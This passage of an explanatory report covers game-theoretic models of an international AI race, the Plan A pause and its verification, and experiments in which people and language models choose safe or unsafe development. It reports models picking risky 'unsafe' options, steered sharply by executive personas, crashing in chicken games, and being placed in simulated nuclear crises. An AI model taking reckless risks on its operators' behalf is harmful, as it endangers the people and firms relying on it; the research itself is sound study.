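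A similar problem appears when Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those of the scenario, where racing from the start carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At first, the leader is too afraid of a race to answer a breakout. After 6.1 months of safety research, racing is safe enough to make the leader's threat to respond believable, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. If full-speed development instead carries a 25 percent risk, avoiding a race is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

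Overtaking a paused leader may also not be decisive. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader during the pause, but the leader still finishes the transition first, at month 39.6, even if it waits the full 36 months to restart. Once the follower is ahead, it has no one to copy, and its own research is much slower. A breakout is therefore worth 3.2 only if the follower can use a temporary lead, for example to attack or coerce its rival.

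Racing remains an equilibrium even when cooperation is possible. The Center for American Progress quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If both governments believe this about each other, they will race even when a verified pause would be better for both.

### What inspections reveal

In Gan's example, monitoring costs each country 0.86 at the start of the pause, more than the 0.8 it would spend on development in a race. The summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, suggests that verification might add only 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. This leaves out some of what a government would spend on detecting secret projects, but money may be less of an obstacle than Gan's example implies.

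Secrecy could be a greater obstacle. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they help its rival attack or outcompete it. If no level of inspection does both, the states can't make a deal. Their model leaves out the budget cost of monitoring, which they consider negligible compared with the cost of arming, whereas Gan's model includes only resource costs. Halving the price of inspections would therefore make the agreement in Gan's model last longer, but it might not reduce the secrecy problem at all.

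Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States could not confirm that the programmes had ended, and it invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which states could count by spying alone.

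Large data centres are also hard to hide, but inspectors would have to go inside to check how the chips were being used, and a centre that also ran military or intelligence systems would be the most dangerous to open. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this trade-off among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. As a rough illustration, suppose each country lost 0.5 in security by admitting inspectors, however often they came. Only 1.0 of the gain from cooperation would be left to offset the burden of monitoring, and Gan's agreement would end just before month 6 instead of at month 18.9.

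### Plan A's five-year pause

A five-year pause is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. If that example is extended to 60 months and monitoring costs half what Gan assumes, cooperation lasts until about month 37. Monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes for the countries to keep cooperating until too little time remains for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart. That may be achievable if verification is as cheap as Kokotajlo suggests.

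But Plan A differs from the example in ways that affect the result. The countries raise their AI systems' permitted capability together before the pause, so they would be closer to equals than to a leader and a follower, but a secret project would have far fewer chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the countries would send all new chips to audited data centres and track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones. The plan's designers calculate that a project with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks as the cheat's computing power keeps doubling. If inspectors could keep new chips out of secret projects, they would remove that cause.

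The growing stock of audited chips would still be dangerous if a country openly abandoned the deal and used its own chips. Plan A keeps adding chips because they are easier to guard than ideas and extra computing power lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that Tom Davidson criticised this as adding "dry tinder", and suggests a version of the plan that limits computing power instead.

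To keep years of chip production from giving either country a faster start in a new race, the plan would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, explains that neither country could defend its centres there, so each would destroy its own chips to keep the other from seizing them. Both would then return to smaller stocks agreed in advance. The plan would fail if a country found a way to keep its chips, or if the two fought over the sites.

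Plan A's openness about research also involves a tradeoff, because it may make cheating easier to detect but leave less time to respond. The co-author estimates that publishing nearly all training code and algorithms would give outsiders 90 percent of the information that matters for safety decisions, but would let secret projects use about 38 percent of all progress. Letting only selected auditors see the research would reduce these figures to 40 and 24 percent. In Gan's model, such leaks count as diffusion, and halving the diffusion rate increases the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

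*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats the collapse of the deal as a bigger danger than a secret project. It cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, and puts the chance of a secret project overtaking the deal, or being on track to, at about 20 percent. If the annual risk of breakdown or serious degradation were constant, the chance of either happening during a five-year pause would be about 29 percent.

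## How people and AI models behave in race experiments

Game theorists usually assume that players work out their best choice and make it. Researchers have tested this by having people and language models play games in which they race to build a new technology. They choose how fast to build it, not how fast the finished system acts.

### A race in which players copy success

The game comes from an evolutionary model, in which players copy whoever is earning more instead of calculating a best reply. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) described an early version, and the final version, *To Regulate or Not*, appeared in 2020. Each round, a safe player advances one step and an unsafe player advances s steps. The first to finish wins a prize, and players who finish together share it. A player loses everything with probability p if it is always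 unsafe and p/2 if it is unsafe half the time.

If the prize is large and close, the smaller payoffs along the way hardly matter. Two unsafe players then reach the prize s times as fast as two safe ones but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both are better off safe if

p > 1 − 1/s,

which is 33 percent when s is 1.5. But copying leads players to safety only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s),

or 78 percent. The 3 appears because an unsafe player wins the whole prize from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one, while a safe player wins half or nothing. Between 33 and 78 percent, everyone would do better if all were safe, yet unsafe play spreads. Below 33 percent, the players gain by taking the risk, so a rule against it would make them worse off.

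Han and colleagues also included players who play safe in the first round and then copy their rival's last move. These players don't help when the prize is close, because an unsafe rival takes the lead in the first round and keeps it. When the prize is far off, they make safe play more common even if unsafe work is hard to detect. *To Regulate or Not* found that the main results also hold when a setback harms everyone in the race.

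### What people did when they raced for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a version of this game. Their main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each participant ran a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round, after seeing the rival's previous choice and current position. Safe development moved the company forward 1 step, and unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

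The leader at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid between 0.6 and 2.4 units, and unsafe play always paid more than safe play. But a winner or tied player, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

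For two players who pick one kind of development and never change, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that when the maximum risk is below about 51.5 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe. Between 51.5 and 92.1 percent, both safe and both unsafe are equilibria, and above 92.1 percent only both safe is. The groups with a maximum risk of 60 and 90 percent were therefore in assurance games. The 10 percent group was in deadlock, since both players do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe. No group was in a prisoner's dilemma, which requires a maximum risk between about 13.2 and 51.5 percent.

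The two assurance games require very different amounts of trust. At 60 percent, a player should choose safety only if it thinks the chance that its rival will be unsafe is below about 32 percent. At 90 percent, it should choose safety unless it thinks that chance is above 97 percent.

People chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, compared with 64 percent when the maximum risk was 10 percent.

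A player who can change course needs only one unsafe move to beat an always-safe rival by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback and raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to about 99. Unconditional safety is therefore not an equilibrium once players can adapt. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that unsafe play throughout is the equilibrium outcome when the maximum risk is 10 or 60 percent. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival, so two such players stay safe to the end. People's behaviour did not show this sharp change between 60 and 90 percent either.

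An evolutionary version of the model can reproduce the observed pattern, but only if players hardly respond to payoffs. In the best-fitting version, a player comparing its strategy with one that earns 50 units more switches to it 62 percent of the time, not much more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

### What predicted unsafe choices

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected attitude to risk to affect how often people chose unsafe development. The data supported neither prediction. People's choices in a gambling task before the race did not predict how they played in it.

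Participants played unsafe less often at 60 and 90 percent than at 10 percent, but this result is also uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing the earlier results, and it had a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of it but 23 percent of the 60 percent group. In regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the 10 percent group and the others are not statistically significant.

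The other findings come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns that were not predicted in advance. The clearest is that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had. In one regression, a person with a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe development would have about a 70 percent chance after a rival's unsafe move. People whose first move was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

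Some of the first pattern may reflect lasting differences between pairs. In a regression that accounts for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, the estimated effect of a rival's unsafe move is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance. But this method could hide some real imitation, because two people who copy each other would look like a consistently safe or unsafe pair.

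The evidence that falling behind causes unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players have just been safe, being one step further behind raises a 50 percent chance of unsafe play to about 57 percent. This effect is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance when the regression leaves out players' first moves. The estimates are reversed after a player's own unsafe move, when players who were further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. These results therefore give only a little support to the laggard's temptation to race in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

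### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues gave the same two-player game to seven language models, most of them small and cheap. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, ten at each risk level. Over the first five rounds, play was unsafe 17 percent of the time for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent, and people averaged 56 percent.

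The study gives rates by maximum risk for five of the models. The prediction in the first row comes from the study's reconstruction of the evolutionary model, with players who respond strongly to payoffs.

| Share of choices that were unsafe | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People (from round two) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
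| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Pham and colleagues describe the models' policies, meaning their rules for choosing a move in each situation, as extreme. An extreme policy produces nearly the same behaviour every time, whether extremely safe or extremely unsafe. The researchers sorted people's races into four common patterns. The most cautious pattern accounted for 99 percent of GPT-5-nano's races and 39 percent of people's. GPT-5.4-nano was the main exception, with races in all four patterns.

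Claude Opus 5 followed the clearest rule. It chose the unsafe option in almost every round at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Its overall unsafe rate of about a third implies that it also chose the safe option at 60 percent risk. If two players each make the same choice in every round, this rule gives both the best available equilibrium at every risk level. But Opus 5 was playing a copy of itself, which followed the same rule. If it had stayed safe at 60 percent risk against a rival that was always unsafe, it would have earned 5.4 on average while the rival earned 48.6.

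Two populations can also have similar averages for different reasons. GPT-5.4-nano acted unsafely about as often as people did, but a rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what a person would do next, did little to predict what the model would do. A firm that chose this model because its average looked human would find that it responds differently than people do when a rival slows down.

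It isn't clear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. Its rate of unsafe play ranged from zero to about 33 percent depending on the story around the game, even though the rules and payoffs stayed the same. Larger models may do better, but we can't tell from their moves alone whether they calculated the odds or reacted to the word "unsafe".

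Instructions affected most models much more than the risk level did. The researchers added a description of the company's executive, in six versions ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious version to the least cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The most and least cautious people differed by only about five points, which could have been chance.

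### Restraint in prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt

A single race game can't show whether models behave differently in different kinds of game. Cobben and colleagues tested 15 language models on 1,535 high-stakes stories from their benchmark, GT-HARMBENCH. In one story, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly. Each model chose for each side without being told the other side's choice, and the researchers recorded how often the result was best for the two sides together. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, that result is mutual cooperation. These are the results for four models and the average for all 15.

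| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 77% | 57% |

Players who care only about the stated payoffs would never cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, but they might in a stag hunt (also called an assurance game). Gemini 3 Flash came fairly close to this pattern. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, even though only the stag hunt rewards a player for matching a cooperative rival.

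Caution may explain some of this. In a stag hunt, the uncooperative option protects a player if the other player fails to cooperate. A model trained to avoid the worst outcome for its user could therefore choose to race even when beating its rival is not its goal.

Much of the cooperation depended on the stories. When the researchers removed them and showed only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, the models chose the equilibrium, in which neither side cooperates, about 91 percent of the time. Adding payoff numbers to the stories in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken lowered the rate of jointly best outcomes by about 11 percentage points on average. So an AI executor that receives its task as a table of costs and revenues might show less restraint than one that reads about the people who could be hurt.

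Cobben and colleagues also told six of the models about arrangements that might help. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side raised the rate of jointly best outcomes by 31 percentage points. In chicken, however, messages raised the rate at which both sides went straight ahead and crashed from 6 percent to 26 percent, and contracts raised it to 38 percent, because models that expected the other side to swerve often kept going. In any race that is a game of chicken, a promise of restraint can likewise encourage a rival to keep racing.

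### From £2 to a company's future

The people in the experiment raced for £2, far less than what a company or state stands to win or lose. Larger stakes might make players more careful, but they would also make the prize more tempting, so it is hard to say which way the small stakes bias the results. The participants were also individuals who played one race, without advisers or any way to talk to their rivals. Executives who have met each other and can negotiate might find it easier to agree on restraint.

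The risk was also private, since a setback hurt only the player who had been unsafe. In most models of the race to advanced AI, a loser can also be harmed by its rival's mistakes. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a shared disaster makes teams less careful. The experiment can't show whether people would feel differently about a choice that could ruin a stranger as well as themselves.

Players had unusually good information. They saw their rival's last move and exact position, without delay or false alarms, yet they still chose unsafe moves more than half the time. This suggests that monitoring alone won't produce restraint, although the race was short, so players had little future cooperation to protect. With a prize of 100 and only a unit or two at stake in each round, taking the lead near the end could be worth more than all the earlier rounds together.

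Repeating the experiment with the exploratory findings registered as predictions would show whether those findings hold. A researcher could also place players ahead or behind at random. In the existing data, a player's position depends on their earlier moves, so people who prefer unsafe moves are more often in front.

### When a model sets the pace

Language models are poor stand-ins for human executives in experiments, but they may become players in real races. A contractor could let its AI executor decide which offers need a person's approval, which would affect how fast the system acts. An AI company could let a model decide when to stop testing and start the next training run, which would affect how fast new systems appear.

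*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) puts leading AI models in charge of states in seven simulated nuclear crises. Their options include proposing a ceasefire and launching nuclear attacks on cities. Some scenarios have a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and some give a side reasons to strike first. The turn limits test whether a model acts before an opportunity ends, but not what happens when two systems respond to each other faster than people can follow.

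If many firms used the same model, their choices would be much more alike than those of human managers. With human managers, some pairs of contractors would check their offers and others would race, but if all the contractors used a model with one fixed policy, almost every pair might check, or almost none. An update to the model could then move the whole market from one equilibrium to the other overnight, even if no firm had changed its view of its rivals.

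A firm that uses a cautious AI model might not stay cautious. If it lost orders to a faster rival, it could switch to the rival's AI model. This kind of copying drives the evolutionary model of Han and colleagues. The firm might not need to switch, because in the race experiment, a description of a bolder executive made the same AI model far less safe.
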